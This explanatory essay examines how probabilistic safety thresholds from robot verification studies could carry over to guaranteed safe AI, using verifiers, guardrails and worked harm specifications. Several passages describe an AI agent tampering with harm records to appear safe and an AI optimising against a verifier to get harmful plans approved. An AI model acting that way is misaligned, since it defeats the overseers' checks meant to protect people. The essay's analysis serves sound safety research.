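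The observed frequency of catastrophes is zero, which is far too optimistic as an estimate of their probability. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this catastrophe can't happen." Of the many prior distributions that fit this belief, the method picks the one that gives the highest expected failure probability after the data are taken into account. Here it puts the remaining 10% on a single value, about 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of steps in the unsafe state without a catastrophe. If the failure probability were much higher, a catastrophe would probably have happened already, and a much lower value would add less to the expected failure probability.

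If θ is the prior confidence that the catastrophe can't happen, its expected probability per step is at most

(1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))^n.

With θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, this is 0.1 / (0.9 × 1,001) × 0.368 ≈ 0.000041. Raising θ to 0.99 lowers it to 0.0000037, about the same reduction as collecting eleven times as much data. The result therefore depends heavily on where the confidence θ comes from.

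The paper's abstract mentions data from a real deployment, but the mission data are simulated, with assumed probabilities that refer to information from a European research project. This makes it possible to compare the estimates after 49 missions with the true values:

| Transition | Prior | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search to next stage, first speed | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.047 to 0.062 | 0.05 |
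| Search to poor visibility, first speed | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Poor visibility back to search | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Transition labelled y | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0014 to 0.0032 | 0.001 |
| Unsafe state to catastrophe | 90% confident that it is 0 | 0.000032 | 0.00001 |

Before the fiftieth mission, the probability of success was between 0.857 and 0.961, and the probability of a catastrophe was between 0.0008 and 0.00155. During the mission, both ranges widened for about 100 steps and then generally narrowed as data came in.

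The range for y does not include the true value. The study's ranges reflect uncertainty about the prior guess, but not random variation in the sample. For the first row of the table, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.043 to 0.066, which is wider than the study's range. The ranges for success and catastrophe are therefore probably too narrow.

The catastrophe estimate is about three times too high, which is on the safe side. By the formula, however, it would fall below the true value after about 4,100 steps in the unsafe state without a catastrophe, or roughly 150 missions at the rate the data suggest. A vehicle with the true probability of 0.00001 has a 96% chance of completing that many steps without a catastrophe. The mathematics is sound, but the method's conservatism depends on the belief it starts from, and the 90% belief happened to be false in this simulation.

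A later study, *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023), did set a threshold. A simulated underwater vehicle inspects six mooring chains of floating wind turbines and cleans those that need it. The requirement is `P<=0.05 [ F "damage" ]`, meaning that the probability of damage ever occurring must be at most 5%. It again has no time limit, and the paper gives no reason for the 5%. Before each cleaning attempt, the vehicle checks the possible plans for the remaining chains. At the third chain, all eight plans were acceptable at first, but after two failed attempts, three had been ruled out. The third attempt succeeded.

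The prior gave about 88% probability to damage rates below roughly 10^-8 and another 10% to rates up to roughly 10^-7, leaving up to 2% for higher rates. After 1,000 time units without damage, the worst-case estimate of the damage rate can be as high as 0.02 × 0.368 / (0.88 × 1,000) ≈ 8 × 10^-6, hundreds of times higher than 10^-8. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the last 2%, which experts can say least about.

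### What testing can show

Testing the real machine requires no model, but it takes a very large number of runs to show that failures are rare. If the failure probability per run is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. So n runs without a failure support only the claim that p is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that p is below one in ten million therefore takes about 30 million runs without a failure. A robot doing ten-minute tasks around the clock would need about 570 years to complete them, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million runs. If a software update changes the robot's behaviour, the earlier runs may no longer be valid evidence.

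Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that this 95% means a system worse than the target would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It isn't the probability that the claim is true. They discuss self-driving cars with a fatality probability of 10^-10 per mile. Confirming that figure would take 30 billion miles without a death, and Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads at the time.

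Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to data with a few failures, because self-driving cars sometimes crash. Prior confidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 10^-9, then by their theorem about 7.5 million runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that it is below 10^-7. The assessor still has to justify the initial 90% confidence, perhaps with evidence about a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

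A bounded safety property concerns future failures, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failing. For example, suppose someone is 90% confident that a program can never fail, and it then completes n runs without failing. In the worst case, its probability of failing during the next n runs is about 2.6%. If they had instead started by treating every failure probability as equally likely, the figure would be about 50%.

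### Hazards that the model leaves out

A model contains only the hazards that someone put in, so a test on the real machine can reveal hazards that nobody thought of. The warehouse model has no pallets in doorways, and the first handover model had no slipping grip. A model may also leave out a harm. The dressing robot's model, for example, has no state for pain. A missing hazard is a row error in which the model's probability is zero, so its effect can grow with the horizon like k × e, where e is unknown.

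Some modellers add a catch-all failure rate. In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues model a swarm of delivery drones and give each region a "background failure rate" for unknown hazards and failed collision avoidance. This is better than assuming zero, but someone has to choose the rate, and theirs doesn't depend on how many drones are in the region. The number of pairs that could collide rises from one with two drones to ten with five. In the model, though, an extra drone never makes flying riskier for the others, even though the model is supposed to help an operator decide whether to add drones.

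### Is the calculation still worth doing?

The best argument for model checking is that it can estimate the probability of events too rare to measure by testing. Suppose an accident requires three independent mistakes, each with probability 0.01. The accident then has probability one in a million, and confirming this by testing whole missions would take about 3 million runs. A few thousand trials of each component would estimate each mistake's probability fairly well, and the model checker combines these estimates along every path. But if the mistakes share a cause, such as a dirty lens, the accident could have probability 0.01, which is 10,000 times higher.

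A written model also lets other people find errors. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study of fault-tolerant circuits in which model checking exposed a flaw in an earlier analysis. The printed code for the dressing robot and the radiation robot contains mistakes that readers can find and correct, which they could not do if the papers had published only the results.

A model can rank designs correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a planning system for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors. In a real trial, its policies outperformed existing hand-designed ones. This result supports the ranking but not any particular probability. A ranking is also less reliable if an omitted hazard affects some designs more than others, as with small and large drone swarms.

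Comparisons with simulation and hardware have given mixed results. The quadrotor's simulation agreed with PRISM, but the model's timings came from that simulation, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The handover robot failed with volunteers 24,000 times as often as its first PRISM model predicted. Webster and colleagues closed that gap by adding the failures they had observed to the model, but this method can't account for failures that haven't been observed yet.

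Neither comparison could have confirmed a very small probability. Even with no failures, 100 handovers would show only that the failure probability is below about 3%, and 2,000 simulated flights that it is below about 0.15%.

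## How could an AI harm threshold be specified on these precedents?

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems far more capable than a warehouse vehicle. The main proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
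- A **verifier** checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that other people can check.

The robot studies already have all three components. The world model is a Markov chain or MDP, the specification is a PCTL formula, and the verifier is PRISM. Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as one possible specification language.

A safety guarantee can allow some risk. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and a sound upper bound on the failure probability is level 9.

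Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal is mainly more ambitious than the robot studies. Where the surroundings are too complicated to model by hand, they expect AI systems to help write the world model and human experts to audit it. The model can leave people's behaviour unspecified, as in an MDP, so that the guarantee holds whatever people do. The AI's output takes effect only if it passes the verifier's checks.

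### What do its proponents say about thresholds and periods?

Dalrymple and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to society, ideally through collective deliberation. They mention yearly frequencies for harmful events of different sizes as one way to express it. For the period, they suggest a limited deployment, after which the AI shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again.

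*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) is the plan for a research programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Its example specification requires a probability below 10^-4 that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The plan gives no reason for choosing 10^-4. The example also states no time period, although the plan's general form for such properties includes a start and an end time.

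The other number comes from an online discussion of the framework, where a proponent gave "1 catastrophic event per millennium" as an example of a reasonable risk threshold. They also suggested giving the AI goals that cover only a limited time, as a fail-safe. A critic asked whether this would give up any guarantee about what happens afterwards, which is the familiar problem of harm after the horizon.

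Dalrymple has since dropped ARIA's plan to fund specialised AI for this work, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary abilities soon (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In a revised *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such verifiers is less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. Her plan still describes a harm specification as an upper bound on a probability, compared with doing nothing, and leaves the people affected to work out what level of risk is acceptable.

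### What if nobody knows which model is right?

Robot studies usually compute their results from one model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on an action's probability of harm when the true model is unknown.

The problem is like consulting a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions could hide a danger that only the right member predicts. The highest prediction is a safe upper bound, but in a large committee somebody will nearly always predict disaster. The method therefore ignores theories that are sufficiently implausible given the evidence.

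Plausibility here means a theory's posterior probability, which combines how plausible it seemed at the start (its prior) with how well it predicted the data. The method ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The upper bound is the highest harm probability among the kept theories.

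Here is an example with four theories about one action, and α = 0.05:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Smallest posterior needed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.030 | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.045 | yes |
| C | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.049 | yes |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.050 | no |

The upper bound on the harm probability is 0.2, from theory C, and the posterior-weighted average is 0.038. A guardrail that blocks actions with a harm probability above 0.1 would therefore allow this action if it used the average and block it if it used the upper bound.

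Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the upper bound holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the four theories each have a prior of 0.25. With α = 0.05, δ must be above 0.2, so the confidence is a little under 80%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0025, so theory D is included again and the upper bound rises to 0.9. With a thousand equally plausible theories, α would have to be below 0.00001 for the same confidence. The true theory also has to be on the list, so the method doesn't help with a hazard that none of the theories includes.

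Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails of this kind in a simulated game of up to 25 steps. The agent chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent collected little reward. Explosions were common when α was close to 1, because the guardrail blocked little. In the online discussion of guaranteed safe AI, the proponent who suggested the millennium figure conceded that the approach is most likely to fail by producing an AI that does nothing.

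With a guardrail threshold of 0.1 per action, the agent often died even when the guardrail used the true theory. If every action carried that much risk, the probability of dying within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 0.93. To limit the risk of death over a whole game to 0.01, the threshold per action would have to be about 0.0004.

The method also depends on reliable records of harm. A theory about when harm *happens* and a theory about when the system *records* harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. An agent could therefore appear safe by tampering with the records. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering as a harm in itself, so that the guardrail can try to prevent the first instance.

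### A specification for an agent that orders medicine

Most of the robot studies left out something a reader needs to judge the risk, such as the length of a step or the source of a threshold. A harm specification for an AI agent could avoid this by including the seven items in the table below.

One example would be an AI agent that orders an emergency medicine for 50 hospitals. A language model reads stock levels and suppliers' emails, then places one order a week for each hospital. The model can do nothing else. Separate software blocks any order that is too small or too large and places a standard order instead. All the numbers are invented.

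| Item | Entry for the medicine agent |
|---|---|
| Harm, as a labelled state | A patient needs a dose and the hospital has none |
| Starting conditions | At least ten days' supply in stock; no recall or supplier strike |
| Horizon and its reason | 28 days, because pharmacists recheck the starting conditions every 28 days; this covers four orders and the weeks they supply |
| Threshold and its source | 0.00077 per hospital per 28 days, from the hospitals' medicines board |
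| Number of deployments | 50 hospitals |
| Model and data | MDP with one step per day; 1,560 weeks of delivery and demand records from ten of the hospitals |
| Action if the check fails | The software places standard orders until pharmacists find the cause |

The board decided that one shortage every two years across all 50 hospitals was acceptable, because a neighbouring hospital can usually send a dose in time. That is one shortage per hospital every 100 years, or a probability of about 0.00077 in 28 days. In PRISM's notation, the property is:

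`P<=0.00077 [ F<=28 "no_dose" ]`

The model leaves the language model's orders open and computes the worst case over every order that the software allows. Suppose that even with the smallest allowed orders, a hospital runs out only if a delivery is late in a week of exceptionally high demand. The records contain 16 late deliveries and 8 weeks of exceptional demand. If these are independent, the probability of a shortage in one week is

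16/1,560 × 8/1,560 ≈ 0.000053,

or about 0.00021 over four weeks. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates are about 0.0166 and 0.0101, which raise the four-week probability to 0.00067. The agent still passes, but only just. If the model left out a cause of shortages that affected each hospital once in 800 years, that would use up the remaining margin.

The assumption that late deliveries and exceptional demand are independent matters more, because a snowstorm might delay lorries and fill emergency wards at the same time. If one late delivery in ten came in a week of exceptional demand, the 28-day risk would be about 0.004, more than five times the threshold.

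None of these calculations needs an estimate of how often the language model makes mistakes, which would be hard to get and could change with every update. The software limits the possible orders, and the calculations are based on the worst of them. The software that blocks bad orders must work, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods.

The example also shows a problem with ARIA's formula, which measures harm against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. An agent that never ordered any medicine would cause no harm by that measure, since the hospitals would run out either way. The hospitals' existing way of ordering is a better baseline here.

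### One catastrophe per 1,000 years

The millennium figure converts the same way. A thousand years is about 8.77 million hours, so one catastrophe per 1,000 years is a rate of about 1.1 × 10^-7 per hour for all AI systems together. If 10,000 copies of an AI run at the same time and share this allowance equally, each gets 1.1 × 10^-11 per hour of operation.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Rate for all copies together | 1.1 × 10^-7 per hour |
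| Rate for each of 10,000 copies | 1.1 × 10^-11 per hour |
| Probability for one copy in a ten-minute task | 1.9 × 10^-12 |
| Probability of at least one catastrophe in 10 years | 0.01 |
| Probability of at least one catastrophe in 100 years | 0.095 |

The rate for each copy is almost 90 times stricter than the 10^-9 per flight hour that regulators allow for one catastrophic failure condition in an airliner, but the risk over a century is still nearly 10%. Whether that is reasonable depends on what counts as a catastrophe, which the forum remark doesn't define. Few people would accept a 10% chance of human extinction in a century, but many might if the catastrophe were an accident that kills a hundred people.

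Testing can't confirm such a rate. By the usual rule, 95% confidence would take about 2.6 × 10^11 hours of operation without a failure, or 3,000 years for 10,000 copies. Running more copies doesn't shorten the test, because each extra copy lowers the rate allowed per copy.

When a single copy can cause a catastrophe by itself, dividing the allowance among the copies works even if their failures are correlated. It doesn't work if the catastrophe requires many copies to fail at once.

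For example, suppose each of the 10,000 copies controls a large battery on a country's electricity grid. The grid can cope if one battery switches off, but 1,000 switching off within an hour would cause a national blackout. Each copy wrongly switches off its battery once in 100,000 hours on average. If the errors are independent, one battery switches off about every ten hours and a blackout practically never happens. If every error comes from a shared fault, such as a bad software update, all 10,000 batteries switch off together about once in 11 years. That is nearly 90 times as often as the millennium figure allows, although each copy's error rate is the same in both cases.

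Testing one copy alone would not distinguish between these cases. The model has to include all the copies and the faults they share, with the blackout as the failure state. The hospitals have a similar problem, because if their supplier fails, all 50 may run out at once, with no neighbour able to lend a dose.

Delayed effects cause a different error. Suppose an AI agent writes control software for water treatment plants, and a flaw in the software poisons people five years later. If the agent runs for only one year, its recorded rate of harm per hour of operation is zero. If the developer replaces the agent every year, no version will have a recorded failure while it is in use.

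To avoid this, the specification needs one period for the agent's actions and a longer one for counting the harm they cause. But over a long follow-up, errors in the model can have a larger effect on the result. Five years is 1,826 daily steps, so by the k × e limit, keeping the error in the failure probability below 0.001 would require each day's transition probabilities to be accurate to within about 5 × 10^-7.

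### Does the robot precedent carry over?

The best argument for copying the robot studies is that people can dispute the details of such a specification. A nurse could object that the medicine agent's failure state ignores doses that arrive too late. A statistician could ask about snowstorms, and a patients' group could reject the threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries must state the assumptions behind their risk calculations, so regulators can challenge them.

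Narrow AI systems also resemble robots in that they have a limited set of actions and operate in surroundings that engineers can measure. Dalrymple looks for early applications where the science is well understood, small differences in starting conditions don't make predictions unreliable, and there is an existing controller to compare against. His candidates include electricity grids, supply chains and robots that work around people.

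Choosing a narrower failure state can make a hard problem manageable. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful. Precisely predicting a new virus's effects would mean simulating a whole human body for years, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replies that the machine only needs to refuse any sequence that isn't on a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board. Engineers can check that property, which leaves the risk that the board approves something dangerous.

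Many social harms don't have a substitute like this. A taxiing plane fails at 8 metres from the centre line, but no similar threshold separates an informed public from a misled one. Dickson notes that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Researchers haven't settled on a list of harms either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites seven other attempts to classify AI risks or harms, whose starting points include reported incidents, legislation and government policies. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

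A capable AI can also adapt to the check. A gripper wears out regardless of what the engineer's model omits, but an AI that searches for plans the verifier will approve may find the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. An agent that proposes a few harmful plans by accident will almost certainly have them all blocked, but one that tries ten million will get about ten approved. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a measure that normally tracks harm well may stop doing so once an AI optimises against it.

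There is also much less data. Webster and colleagues could count how often their robot dropped an object, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate of 10^-11 per hour. An analyst could instead start from a prior belief, as in the underwater-vehicle studies, but the estimate would depend mostly on that belief.

### What do the critics say?

Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to a model, and that models of the physical world are rough and reliable only "over short periods of time". His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software failures, but the verification didn't cover the physical landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

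Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as its errors are on the safe side. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare the model with what happens and switch to a simpler backup controller if the two differ. Dickson also says that most advocates believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who works on ARIA's programme, responds that the specification itself may allow some probability of harm.

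Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead whether the backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the check fails, the backup takes over immediately. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the main AI will stay safe for years.

This helps a lot when a reliable backup exists, but the risk of a mistaken check still builds up. One check per minute is about 526,000 checks a year. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly approving a step from which the backup can't recover, the risk for the year would be about 0.0005. The design also needs a safe state to return to. A battery controller can usually go back to a standard charging schedule, but an AI can't take back a dangerous chemical recipe it has published.

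Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework just moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. The medicine example partly supports him, since its result depends on a question about snowstorms that PRISM can't answer. But writing down the model exposed the independence assumption and showed how much the result depends on it. Someone who only listed threats might have included both late deliveries and high demand without working out what happens if they coincide.

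He also argues that the weights of large AI models are far too complicated to verify. Ammann largely agrees, and says that guaranteed safe AI doesn't try to verify them. It checks what the AI proposes to do, much as the hospitals' software checks each order without examining the language model.

In a comment on Ammann's replies, Hatfield-Dodds calls the approach "vaporware" and says he would love to see a demonstration. He also complains that its advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. On the objection that the approach is narrow, Ammann argues that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage, especially if they protect power grids, water supplies and other infrastructure that a dangerous AI might attack. Such protection would reduce the damage the AI could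 do, but it wouldn't provide a failure probability for the AI itself.
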